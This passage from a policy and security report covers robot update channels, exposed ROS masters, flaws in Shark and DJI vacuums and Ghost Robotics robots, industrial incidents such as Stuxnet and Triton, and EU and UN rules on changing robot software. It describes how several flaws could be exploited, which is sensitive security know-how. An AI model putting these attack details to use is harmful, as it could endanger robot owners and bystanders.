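| Several independent approvals | One stolen key or one dishonest employee | Errors that every approver misses; known flaws until the slowest approver signs |

A ban on updates suits a device with very little software, such as a safety controller that only watches a speed sensor and a button. On the Unitree robots, a ban would have left the Bluetooth flaws open permanently, and it wouldn't have kept attackers out, because the UniPwn exploit didn't use the update channel.

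Requiring someone to be physically present at the robot makes mass attacks harder, but it also slows repairs. At 10 minutes per robot, a technician would need almost 1,700 hours to repair a fleet of 10,000. The requirement is also weak for a delivery robot waiting alone on a pavement, because any passer-by can meet it. It works best in addition to a signature, and for rare, dangerous changes such as raising the speed limit.

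Requiring the manufacturer's signature on updates is the usual compromise. It costs little and allows quick repairs, but it depends on one company's competence and on that company staying in business. It can also prevent owners from changing their own robots.

Independent approvals solve part of this problem only if the approvers check different things. The maker might test the software, the fleet operator might try it on a few robots at one depot, and an outside laboratory might check the braking. A public log of approved versions would make it harder to secretly send a harmful version to one victim. For an ordinary fleet, two approvals and a staged rollout seem a sensible default, with a faster route for urgent repairs that still requires two keys.

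### The Jeep recall of 2015

Three incidents show how update channels have worked in use, though only one involves robots. A single incident can prove that a failure or a remedy is possible, and sometimes how it came about, but not how common the failure is. There is also no comparison fleet, so we can't tell what would have happened otherwise.

In January 2014, an outside security tester found that the radio in certain Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles accepted commands from strangers because the maker had left a communications port open by mistake. In a chronology for the regulator, FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, reported that new vehicles began to receive the repair in July 2014. Owners of vehicles already on the road had to wait until 16 July 2015, eighteen months after the discovery. Five days later, a magazine described how researchers had used such flaws to interfere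 with a vehicle's brakes, steering and throttle.

According to *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the long-range attack had to pass through Sprint's mobile network. Sprint could therefore block it. The company tested the block in one market on 22 July and extended it nationwide the next day. Owners didn't have to do anything, and FCA US reported no interruption of services.

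Repairing the vehicles themselves took much longer. FCA US recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), it mailed owners a USB drive with the new software. Its *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 38 per cent of the vehicles as remedied in the first count, filed in October 2015. The figure rose to 68 per cent in the next count and 98.6 per cent in the one filed in July 2017. These totals include vehicles that were inspected and needed no repair, so they overstate how many owners installed the update.

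The network block was quick but incomplete. *NHTSA Recall #15V461000*, a summary of the recall, warned that the block might not cover every vehicle and did not address other means of access. FCA US estimated that a short-range risk remained, within about 30 metres, for the 3 per cent of owners who subscribed to a mobile hot spot. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the road-safety regulator's closing summary, says the short-range route was blocked on 27 July.

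NHTSA reviewed 30 reports in which owners suspected hacking or described odd behaviour, 26 of them made after the magazine article. It confirmed none as hacking and concluded in January 2016 that the remedies "appear to have eliminated" the remote vulnerabilities. By FCA US's count, almost 450,000 vehicles still had no recorded remedy at the end of 2015. For most of those, NHTSA must have relied on the network block to reach its conclusion.

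The case shows that a block outside the vehicle can protect most of a large fleet in about a day, while the repair takes months. FCA US knew of no real attacks before or after the block, so there is no evidence that it prevented any. A robot operator could use the same method if all of the robots are on one mobile network and they need none of the traffic on the route an attacker would use.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

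The second incident was caused by a vendor's own update rather than an attacker. CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors office computers and servers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a new file describing suspicious behaviour, and the machines that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

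The update reached an average of about 109,000 devices a minute, whereas the Code Red worm infected 2,000 a minute at its peak. Updates can spread faster because connected machines request new files from the server automatically, while a worm has to find machines to infect. An update channel therefore deserves more protection than any single robot.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the definition of the new type of file, which called for 21 input values, and the program on each computer, which supplied only 20. Earlier files of this type accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it, and the tests missed the mismatch for the same reason. One of the new entries of 19 July required a specific 21st value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list. This crashed the operating system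 because part of the software runs in the kernel. A checking tool had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It applied none of these safeguards to the file that caused the crash because it classed the file as configuration data rather than code. A robot maker that stages its firmware but sends maps and model weights to the whole fleet at once runs the same risk.

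A signature check would not have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty file, because the file came from the genuine supplier. A staged rollout probably would have limited the damage, because the fault was common enough to show up in a small first group of machines. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected machines first, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since added test groups, gradual rollouts with pauses for observation between stages, and controls that let customers decide when and where they receive such files.

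Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet loaded it. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were connected again. Automatically restoring the last working file might have shortened the recovery considerably, though nobody has tested that on the affected systems.

One incident of this size is not evidence of how often bad updates occur. CrowdStrike had sent out four earlier files of the same type without trouble, and people outside a company seldom hear of a bad update that its first test group catches. But the incident does show that a supplier's good reputation is not a sufficient reason to skip staging.

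### The 2026 flaw in PolyScope 5

Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), an advisory of 11 May, describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs many of the company's arms. PolyScope's Dashboard Server, a service for controlling the arm over a network, passed text it received to the operating system without checking it for hidden commands. UniPwn exploited the same kind of mistake. Anyone who could reach the service could run commands on the robot's computer without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

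The attack works only if the service is switched on, and a company firewall normally blocks traffic from the Internet. But Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*) that the factory networks behind those firewalls are often flat. An attacker who gets into one computer could then reach the arms, and she warned that the damage could extend to a whole fleet. In the vulnerability record reproduced by GCVE (2026), CISA rated the attack as automatable, which is one condition for a worm, but had no evidence of exploitation at the time.

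Version 5.25.1 repairs the flaw, and Universal Robots tells owners to download it from its support site. Unitree fixed part of UniBLEed from its own server, but Universal Robots can't do the same because the flaw is in software on the arm. No single carrier like Sprint can block the port for everyone, since each factory runs its own network. Owners who can't update have to protect themselves by switching off the service, limiting it to trusted computers, or putting the arm behind a firewall.

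Factories have good reasons not to accept updates automatically. A new version might change how an arm moves, and the owner may have to stop production to test it. Like a staged rollout, waiting reduces the risk from a faulty update but leaves some arms exposed to attack for longer. Unlike in a staged rollout, nobody sets a date for the last arms to be updated. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) lists the software as in use worldwide, so the number of arms that remain open to attack may depend on thousands of owners' separate decisions.

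The case is good evidence that robots can stay vulnerable after a repair exists, but it doesn't show how many do, because Universal Robots' advisory doesn't include a count of updated arms. FCA US had to file such a count with its regulator every quarter, and only those filings show how slowly the Jeep repair spread.

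## Records of robots in use

Robot makers rarely have to publish repair counts like FCA US's. Outsiders learn about robots in use from scans for exposed machines, databases of published flaws, and incident reports. None of these records shows how many robots attackers have taken over.

### Internet scans for ROS

The original ROS doesn't check who connects to its master, the central program that keeps track of topics, so the master belongs on a private network. In *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) looked for masters open to the public Internet by scanning about 3.7 billion addresses three times between December 2017 and January 2018. They counted a machine if it answered a few read-only requests the way a ROS master would.

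The three scans found 144, 122 and 102 masters, spread over 28 countries, and more than 70 per cent of them were at universities or research institutions. Only 19, 13 and 12 appeared to be robots with both sensors and actuators, judging by their topic names. Many of the others ran simulators or nothing. The team matched 41 machines across all three scans and 48 across two, so the scans found about 240 different machines.

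The method misses any robot that is switched off, uses another port, or sits behind a router that blocks incoming connections. Each scan took seven weekdays and tried each address at a random moment. A robot online for 8 hours a day would have had a two-in-three chance of being missed by a single scan, and about a 30 per cent chance of being missed by all three. The count of robots could also be too high, because a topic name doesn't prove that a motor is attached.

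The team attacked two of the robots to find out what an outsider could do. One was their own Baxter, a two-armed research robot, which had been reachable for several months because they had forgotten to close a port after a project. They could send it joint positions and change the settings of its arm controller. The other was Herb2 at the University of Washington, whose operators had agreed to the test. The team watched through its camera and played sounds, but could not move its neck until the operators told them the exact format of the command.

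DeMarinis and colleagues saw no sign that anyone else was searching for open masters, but they had only one machine listening for such searches and called the evidence far from conclusive.

These results are now nearly nine years old. *Aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* (2018) followed later that year with software for finding robots on networks, but no recent worldwide count of exposed ROS robots seems to be available. Repeating the old scan would not produce a current count, because ROS 2 has no master for the scan to detect.

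### Shark vacuums and the maker's cloud

An Internet scan would mostly miss robot vacuums, because they connect outward to their maker's cloud service. In July 2026 a researcher who calls himself tokay0 disclosed a flaw in Shark vacuums, made by SharkNinja. Each vacuum identifies itself to the cloud with its own certificate, but on one older model the certificate's permissions were not limited to that vacuum. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026), anyone who extracted the certificate could send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud.

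Tokay0 tested this on two vacuums he had bought. He used the first one's certificate to get root access to the second, a different model, and watched through its camera while it drove around. The second vacuum's own certificate had the correct restrictions, but these limited only the commands it could send to others, so they did not protect it from the commands it received.

*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, who called the Shark flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The cloud service correctly checked who was calling but then let the caller command almost anything. Separate keys for each robot would have made UniPwn much harder, but they were of little use here because one robot's key worked on the rest.

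During 24 hours in one cloud region, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 (44 per cent) belonged to vacuums that sent a reply linked to the command feature, which he took as confirmation that they had it. He did not try to take over any of them, so the figure estimates how many vacuums an attacker could have commanded. It is probably too low for the whole fleet, because it leaves out other regions and vacuums that were offline that day.

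By his account, tokay0 sent SharkNinja the details on 11 March and published on 13 July, after the company had missed a date it promised him. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) dates the repair to 20 July, 131 days after the detailed report. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the flaw (*Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*). It fixed the flaw in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything.

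SharkNinja could have found the mistake itself. Amazon offers its cloud customers an automatic audit that checks for this kind of excessive permission and rates it as critical.

A man accidentally found a similar flaw in vacuums from the drone maker DJI. He built an app to steer his own vacuum with a video game controller, and the app gave him access to roughly 7,000 others in more than 20 countries, according to IAPP's *What an accidental hack of robot vacuums can teach us*. He could see live video and floor plans. DJI has fixed the flaw, but the case suggests that other undiscovered flaws like it may exist.

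### Vulnerability databases

Flaws like these enter the public record when somebody finds one, reports it and gets a CVE number, the identifier that most vulnerability databases use. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, each for its own area. They include some manufacturers, national agencies such as INCIBE, and security companies such as VicOne. VicOne's area covers robot software, firmware and hardware, according to VicOne LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

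A database built from CVE numbers can easily omit a flaw that has no number. SharkNinja questioned whether the vacuum flaw deserved one. Tokay0 applied elsewhere on 11 June and had heard nothing by the time he published. Such a database would then have had no entry for the flaw, which may have exposed more than 600,000 robots.

Alias Robotics started a database only for robot vulnerabilities in 2019. According to the company's *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, anyone can contribute, and the company publishes new vulnerabilities after 90 days, or earlier if the maker has fixed them. The deadline is meant to pressure makers, most of whom were ignoring security flaws completely, according to the company's research.

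The database opened with more than 280 flaws. Most of them appear to be the 236 weaknesses that Alias Robotics had recorded in ROS 2. The company was contributing to ROS 2 and had committed staff to processing its flaws, so the high number may result more from closer scrutiny than from ROS 2 having more flaws than other robot software.

Entries in different databases may also come from the same source. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10269* (2020) concerns a password built into the wireless access point of some mobile robots. Alias Robotics assigned the number, and the record cites the company's own database as confirmation, so the two entries are not independent reports of the flaw.

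A newer database covers robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched it on 2 December 2026 with help from VicOne. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these results from the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby, all records | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
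| Network attack needs no login and no action by the user, robots only | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix, robots only | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effect on physical safety, robots only | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 records required an attacker to touch the hardware. Ninety per cent of the records for AI software had a confirmed fix, a far higher share than for robots. The safety figure is the group's own judgement, not the result of demonstrated attacks. VicOne also has a commercial interest in the results. Its researchers organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village, according to the description on CTFtime, a website for hacking competitions.

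The other 128 robot records lack confirmed evidence of a fix, though some of those flaws may have been fixed. For example, Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 for the G1 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the UniBLEed attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. Whether such a case counts as fixed depends on the database's standard of proof. As with PolyScope, owners may not have installed even a confirmed fix.

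### From published flaws to robots at risk

A database counts a flaw once whether it affects ten robots or a million, so these figures do not show that half of all robots have unrepaired flaws. Suppose one maker has sold 500 robots with ten published flaws and repairs all ten, while another has sold a million with one published flaw and does not repair it. The database would show 10 of 11 flaws repaired, or 91 per cent, but only 0.05 per cent of the robots would be free of published flaws.

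The flaws in a database are not a random sample, because researchers study robots they can afford, and a maker that pays for reports will probably collect more entries than one that ignores them. A robot with no entries may be secure, or nobody may have examined it. To estimate the share of robots at risk, somebody would have to sample robots in use, weighted by the number of each model, and check which software each one runs and who can reach it.

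Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, has at least six entries. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July, lists three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app:

- Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi can open its administration page without a login, watch its cameras, move it and trigger its emergency stop.
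- Somebody with a modified app can join a session unnoticed while the real operator is using the robot.
- An attacker on the local network can disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

The last flaw matters most for containment because an operator who relies on the app to stop the robot may be unable to do so while someone else is steering it. The robot therefore needs a stop that works without the app.

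INCIBE listed no solution for any of the three flaws. Its October 2025 advisory also listed none for three earlier flaws in the Vision 60. INCIBE rated one of those earlier flaws critical because an attacker could imitate the control tablet and take full control of the robot. The robot ran ROS 2 without authentication. Ghost Robotics may have released fixes since INCIBE published these entries.

More detail may be slow to arrive. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) shows that the American national database lists the administration-page flaw as "Deferred", which usually means that its staff have put off analysing it. INCIBE marks all six flaws as not exploited, but it can't inspect every Vision 60, so this can only mean that nobody has reported an attack to it.

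### Incidents that reached physical equipment

An incident appears in the record only if someone notices it, traces it to harmful software and makes it public. The best-documented cases come from industrial plants, and none involved software that targeted robots specifically.

| Incident | Equipment affected | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Motor controllers at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran | Damaged centrifuges, perhaps about 1,000 |
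| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia | Plant shut down, no reported injuries |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Factory computers at Renault and Honda | Production stopped |
| WannaCry variant, 2018 | Chip-making machines at TSMC in Taiwan | Production stopped |

Only Stuxnet is known to have sent machines commands to cause physical harm. The worm spread among Windows computers, partly on USB drives, so it could reach machines with no Internet connection. Some of its files had valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies. When it found controllers set up like those at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, it changed how fast the centrifuges spun and hid the change from the operators.

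The security company Symantec found that the centrifuge motors normally ran at about 1,064 hertz, and that Stuxnet at times raised this to 1,410 hertz or cut it to 2 hertz. An upper speed limit in the motor drives that the controllers could not change would have blocked the increase but not the cut. A robot's motors may also need limits on sudden slowing as well as on speed, for example when the robot is carrying somebody.

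In the Triton attack, intruders got into the safety controllers that were supposed to shut a plant down in an emergency. The controllers had a key switch that can block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows it. Any protection that depends on somebody turning a key back has this weakness. The security company FireEye reported that the intruders' code failed a check that the controllers' processors perform on each other, and the controllers unexpectedly shut the plant down. FireEye believed the intruders were preparing to cause physical damage.

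WannaCry was built to lock files for ransom and had no commands for industrial machinery. Renault stopped several factories in May 2017, partly to keep the worm from spreading, and Honda halted its Sayama plant for a day in June. In August 2018 a variant reached TSMC through a new machine that staff had connected without checking it for viruses. TSMC at first expected the incident to cut that quarter's revenue by about 3 per cent. Microsoft had patched the flaw the worm used in March 2017, almost 17 months before the TSMC infection.

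These cases call for different defences. Dividing the network and keeping backups would have reduced the stoppages, but a speed limit on the factory's robots would not. Limits have to be built into the machine to guard against commands like Stuxnet's, because backups only help with the repair. A worm that only crashes the main computer could still injure somebody if the robot can't stop safely.

The record probably overstates how common stoppages are compared with sabotage. A stopped car factory is obvious, and the company has to explain late deliveries. Sabotage can look like wear, and Stuxnet damaged centrifuges for months before outsiders discovered it. If a hijacked robot arm made slightly bad welds, the factory might replace the arm and never check its software.

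Strangers have taken control of home robots, with less serious results. Australia's ABC News reported in 2024 that people had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the loudspeakers. One vacuum chased its owner's dog. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* says that an attacker could also use robot vacuums to spy on their owners. The Ecovacs cases became public because the intruders made noise. An intruder who only watched through the camera would have been much harder to notice.

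A separate advisory from the American agency CISA, *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, lists flaws in several Ecovacs models that could let an attacker send them malicious updates. A vacuum that accepts such an update could stay under the attacker's control after its owner changes the password.

### No confirmed worm among robots

A search of public databases, advisories and press reports up to early December 2026 found no confirmed worm spreading among robots in use. The closest cases are the laboratory attacks on Unitree humanoids, which passed from one robot to a second, and the factory worms, which spread between Windows computers.

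The lack of reported outbreaks is fairly good evidence against a large one that made robots move or stopped whole fleets, because many owners would have noticed. It is weak evidence against one that left robots working normally. In 2016 the Mirai worm infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices that still had their default passwords, and used them to flood websites with traffic. A robot with the same weakness could have been infected and kept working normally, giving its owner little reason to investigate. Anyone counting infections from outside would have seen only its Internet address, not what kind of device it was.

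Unfamiliar connections, which a throttle would limit, are also a sign of infection. An operator who records them could find an infected robot even if it still delivers its parcels on time.

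## Legal rules on changing robot software

Until recently, few laws required a robot maker to record changes to its software or to repair flaws after the sale. New European rules take effect in stages between 2026 and 2028. They show what makers must do, and it is too early to say whether robots will become harder to attack as a result. Which rules apply depends on the kind of machine:

| Machine | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | UN vehicle rules |
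|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pavement delivery robot | Normally yes | Yes | No |
| Household robot vacuum | No, as a domestic appliance | Yes | No |
| Passenger car | No | No | Yes |
| Robot designed only for military use | No | No | No |

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Makers may continue to supply machines that they placed on the market under the directive before that date.

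Several of its safety requirements concern software. The maker must identify the software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to its configuration, legitimate or not. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard.

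The control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by outsiders to create a hazard. After UniPwn, it would be hard to argue that a similar Bluetooth attack was unforeseeable. But the regulation does not require any particular protection, such as signed updates or a separate key for each robot. Whether a robot's protections are adequate will depend largely on technical standards and on how strictly national authorities check.

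The control system must also log interventions and each version of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must cover five years from each upload, and its only purpose is to let the maker prove compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. The rule gives an owner who suspects a break-in no right to the log. It also doesn't require the maker to store the log where an attacker with root access can't delete it, although a log on the robot's main computer would be of little use after such an attack.

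For most robots, the maker can check compliance with the Machinery Regulation without an outside body. The main exception is a machine that uses "self-evolving" machine learning for a safety function, such as deciding when to stop for a person. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the exception covers a neural network that the maker trained once and then froze.

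The European Union amended these rules with effect from 27 July 2026. Most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, no longer applies directly to machinery that contains AI. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* describes a further amendment, which concerns paperwork and technical specifications, not the protection of software.

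### When a change makes its author a manufacturer

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the legal duties of its manufacturer. A software change counts if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the machine was first sold or used, and the original maker did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
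3. The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or further measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose a delivery company raises its robots' speed limit from 1 to 3 metres per second, a change the maker had not planned. A collision would then involve nine times as much energy. If the robots need another laser scanner connected to the safety controller to remain safe, the company has made a substantial modification. This is true even if the company leaves out the scanner, because the definition depends on what the change requires.

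The company would then have to assess the risks, prepare technical documentation, declare on its own responsibility that the robots comply, and keep the documents for ten years. Private owners who modify their own robots for their own use are exempt. Importers and distributors face a stricter test, because they count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change requires no new guard. A dealer who installs other software before selling a robot therefore takes a greater legal risk than a customer who does the same afterwards.

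The third condition fits a factory press better than a robot. If harmful or careless software makes a robot dangerous, the obvious remedy is often to restore the old software, which requires no guard. It is unclear from the text whether such a change is substantial.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Machinery Regulation deals mainly with the state of a machine when it is sold. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, adds duties for the years after the sale. It covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but makers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026.

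A maker must handle flaws and provide security updates, normally for free, throughout a support period. This period must reflect how long the product is expected to be used and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. A factory arm may run for fifteen years, so its maker would struggle to justify only five years of support. These duties also cover third-party components, so the maker of the delivery robot could not leave flaws in the purchased navigation program for the supplier to handle.

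Cloud services count as part of the product if the maker provides them and the robot needs them for one of its functions. The Shark vacuum flaw and part of UniBLEed were in cloud services, so a law covering only the software on the robot would not have applied to them.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, consumer products should generally install security updates automatically, but users must be able to switch this off. The Act makes an exception for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations, so owners of robot arms running PolyScope can decide when to update. The maker must still tell them about security flaws and offer fixes without delay.

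Makers must provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. An owner can then fix a flaw without also accepting a new way of walking or a new app, and the fix is easier to test because less of the software changes. Separating the two is harder on a robot where one large program handles both communication and motion.

The separation also matters legally because the Cyber Resilience Act has its own test for a substantial modification. An update that only reduces the security risk normally doesn't count. A new feature may count if it changes the product's purpose or increases the security risk in a way the maker had not foreseen. If it does count, the maker must check compliance again. For example, adding remote control over the Internet to a robot that previously worked only on a local network could be substantial under the Cyber Resilience Act because it gives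 attackers a new way in. Under the Machinery Regulation, the same change would be substantial only if it also created a need for new physical protection.

When a maker learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a repair or other remedy becoming available. The maker must also inform affected users.

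This duty covers only flaws that somebody has exploited maliciously, without the owner's permission. The Ecovacs intrusions would probably have triggered it, but UniPwn and UniBLEed probably would not have, since the known attacks using them were by researchers on robots they were entitled to test. Authorities don't have to publish the reports they receive, but the reports should give them a better record of attacks on robots than anyone has now.

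### Approval of vehicle updates

Cars are covered by the most developed legal scheme for changing the software of a moving machine. Public authorities check the maker's update process before the cars go on sale, under two United Nations regulations that the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024.

UN Regulation 155 requires a vehicle manufacturer to show an approval authority that it has a working system for finding, assessing and reducing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks at suppliers. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must also show that it has applied the system to the vehicle type being approved, continue to monitor attacks, and report to the authority at least once a year.

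UN Regulation 156 covers the updates themselves. In outline, an update goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer records which vehicles will receive the update and checks that it is compatible with their hardware and software.
2. It assesses whether the update affects safety or any feature that an authority has approved, such as the brakes. If it changes an approved feature, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update.
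3. The vehicle checks that the update is genuine and unaltered.
4. For an update sent by radio, the vehicle must have enough power to finish and must be in a state in which it can install the update safely. If installing it while driving could be unsafe, the vehicle must be impossible to drive until it has finished.
5. If the installation fails, the vehicle returns to the earlier version or goes into a safe state.

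Approved software can also carry an identification number, which an inspector can read from a car years after the sale and compare with the approval to find out what is running. The Machinery Regulation also requires a robot to identify its safety software, but it does not require an authority to approve each change that affects safety.

The scheme would have required Fiat Chrysler to have a process for dealing with the Jeep flaw, but would not have set a deadline for repairing the cars. Neither regulation sets a minimum share of vehicles that must receive an update. The scheme also relies on a manufacturer that controls the software and has staff to document each release. A pavement robot company could work this way, but a laboratory that changes its robot's software several times a day could not.

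### ISO 10218 and industrial robots

Most of the detailed requirements for factory arms come from standards. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot's maker and another for the company that builds it into a production cell. The 2025 edition, the first revision since 2011, added cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. An engineer therefore has to consider whether someone with unauthorised access could, for instance, switch off a speed limit or restart an arm while a person is inside its fence. The standard does not cover theft of production data unless the theft also creates a physical hazard. For detailed methods, engineers can use IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems.

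The standard is not itself a law, and a maker may prove that its machine complies with the Machinery Regulation in another way. A maker that follows a European standard gets a legal presumption of compliance, but only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers. The division into two parts helps with containment because the company that connects the arm to a factory network is often not the one that built it. In the PolyScope case, the flaw was in the maker's software, but whoever installed the arms was responsible for the flat network that let an attacker reach them.

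### American restrictions on foreign drones

The European rules try to get makers to provide more repairs. American restrictions on foreign drones treat the maker as a possible attacker, which conflicts with the need for updates. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that poses a national security risk. New models on the list can't get the approval they need for sale in the United States, but models that already had approval could stay on sale and in use.

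The FCC's rules also restrict later changes to approved equipment on the list, which can include new firmware. Applied strictly, the rules could have blocked software updates to drones still in use, leaving any flaws unfixed. The FCC therefore made a temporary exception, initially until 1 January 2027, for software and firmware updates that protect users, such as fixes for security flaws.

The exception makes sense if the main danger is a criminal exploiting a known flaw, but less sense if it is the maker, which could disguise a harmful update as a repair. Independent approval of each update would address that second danger better than a deadline. The December 2025 listing covered drones but not walking or wheeled robots, so it did not stop updates for machines such as the Unitree G1.

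### A university's own walking controller

Suppose a university in the EU buys a four-legged robot in 2028 and replaces its walking controller with a neural network trained in simulation. Staff and students test the robot in a laboratory and later on the campus. The likely result depends on how they go about it:

| What the university does | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
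| Uses an interface the maker provides for this purpose and stays within its stated limits | Probably no manufacturer's duties | None |
| Loads a controller the maker did not foresee, which makes further protection necessary | May become the manufacturer | None while the robot stays in house |
| Publishes the controller free of charge as open-source software | Probably none from publication alone | Normally none |
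| Sells modified robots under its own name | Becomes the manufacturer | Becomes the manufacturer |

The research exemption in the Machinery Regulation covers only machines "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A prototype built by the university could qualify, but a mass-produced robot probably doesn't, even if the maker sells an education version. Tests on the campus also take place outside the laboratory. The exemption for private owners doesn't apply either, because the university's staff use the robot for their work.

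The outcome depends mainly on the three conditions for a substantial modification. If the maker sells the robot with an interface for custom controllers, it has foreseen this kind of change, though perhaps not one that makes the robot run twice as fast. If the new controller makes the robot fall more often, the risk has increased. The university might then put a fence around the test area. A plain fence needs no change to the robot's safety control system, so it probably wouldn't meet the third condition. A gate that stops the robot when opened might meet it, because the gate has to be connected to that system. A harness that catches the robot might count as a measure to ensure stability.

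If the modification is substantial, the university has to do the risk assessment, documentation and declaration itself. It could normally do this without an outside body. But if the network keeps the robot from falling on people, an authority might consider the network a safety function, and if it also keeps learning during use, an outside body would have to assess it. Whether or not the modification is substantial, the university still has an employer's ordinary duties to protect its staff.

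The Cyber Resilience Act covers products supplied to others in the course of a commercial activity, so it does not apply to a university that modifies a robot only for its own research. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the university lends the robot to a company as part of a paid project.

The regulation requires the original maker to protect safety-critical software against corruption. Some makers may take this as a reason to block all outside software, but the regulation also requires machines to record legitimate interventions, so they must presumably allow some. On a wheeled robot, the maker can lock the safety controller and leave the rest open. On a legged robot, the walking controller may also be safety-critical, because the robot can fall on someone if that controller fails. The regulation doesn't specify how a maker should protect the walking controller while letting a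 university replace it.

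## Costs for research and adaptation

Software restrictions limit researchers' access, slow robots' adaptation to new tasks and places, make owners depend on the maker for repairs, and reduce the number of outsiders who test the robot's security. For example, a university that can't replace its robot's walking controller may lose a research project, even though the restriction may not make the robot any harder to attack. No study appears to have measured any of these effects across many robots or laboratories. The evidence comes from individual cases, which show that the effects occur but not how large they are overall.

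### Locked and developer editions

Unitree sells its four-legged Go2 in editions that differ in what the owner may program. According to Robozaps' *Unitree Go2 Review* (2026), a marketing blog post, the Air cost about $1,600 and the Pro about $2,800 in early 2026, while the EDU edition for universities, with full developer access, cost about $14,500. The EDU also has a more powerful computer and extra sensor ports, so developer access accounts for only part of the nearly $12,000 difference between it and the Pro. Still, if a laboratory that studies how robots move in groups could program the Pro, it could buy ten for about the price of two EDUs.

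Some buyers discover the restriction only after purchase. In *Can not run example code*, Emiske asked a reseller's forum why a program would not run on a newly bought Go2 Pro and learned that the model is not programmable. In *Upgrade from Unitree Go1 Pro to Unitree Go1 Edu*, Fran25 asked the same forum about converting an older robot. The reseller passed on Unitree's answer that this was impossible, but said some owners had done it themselves.

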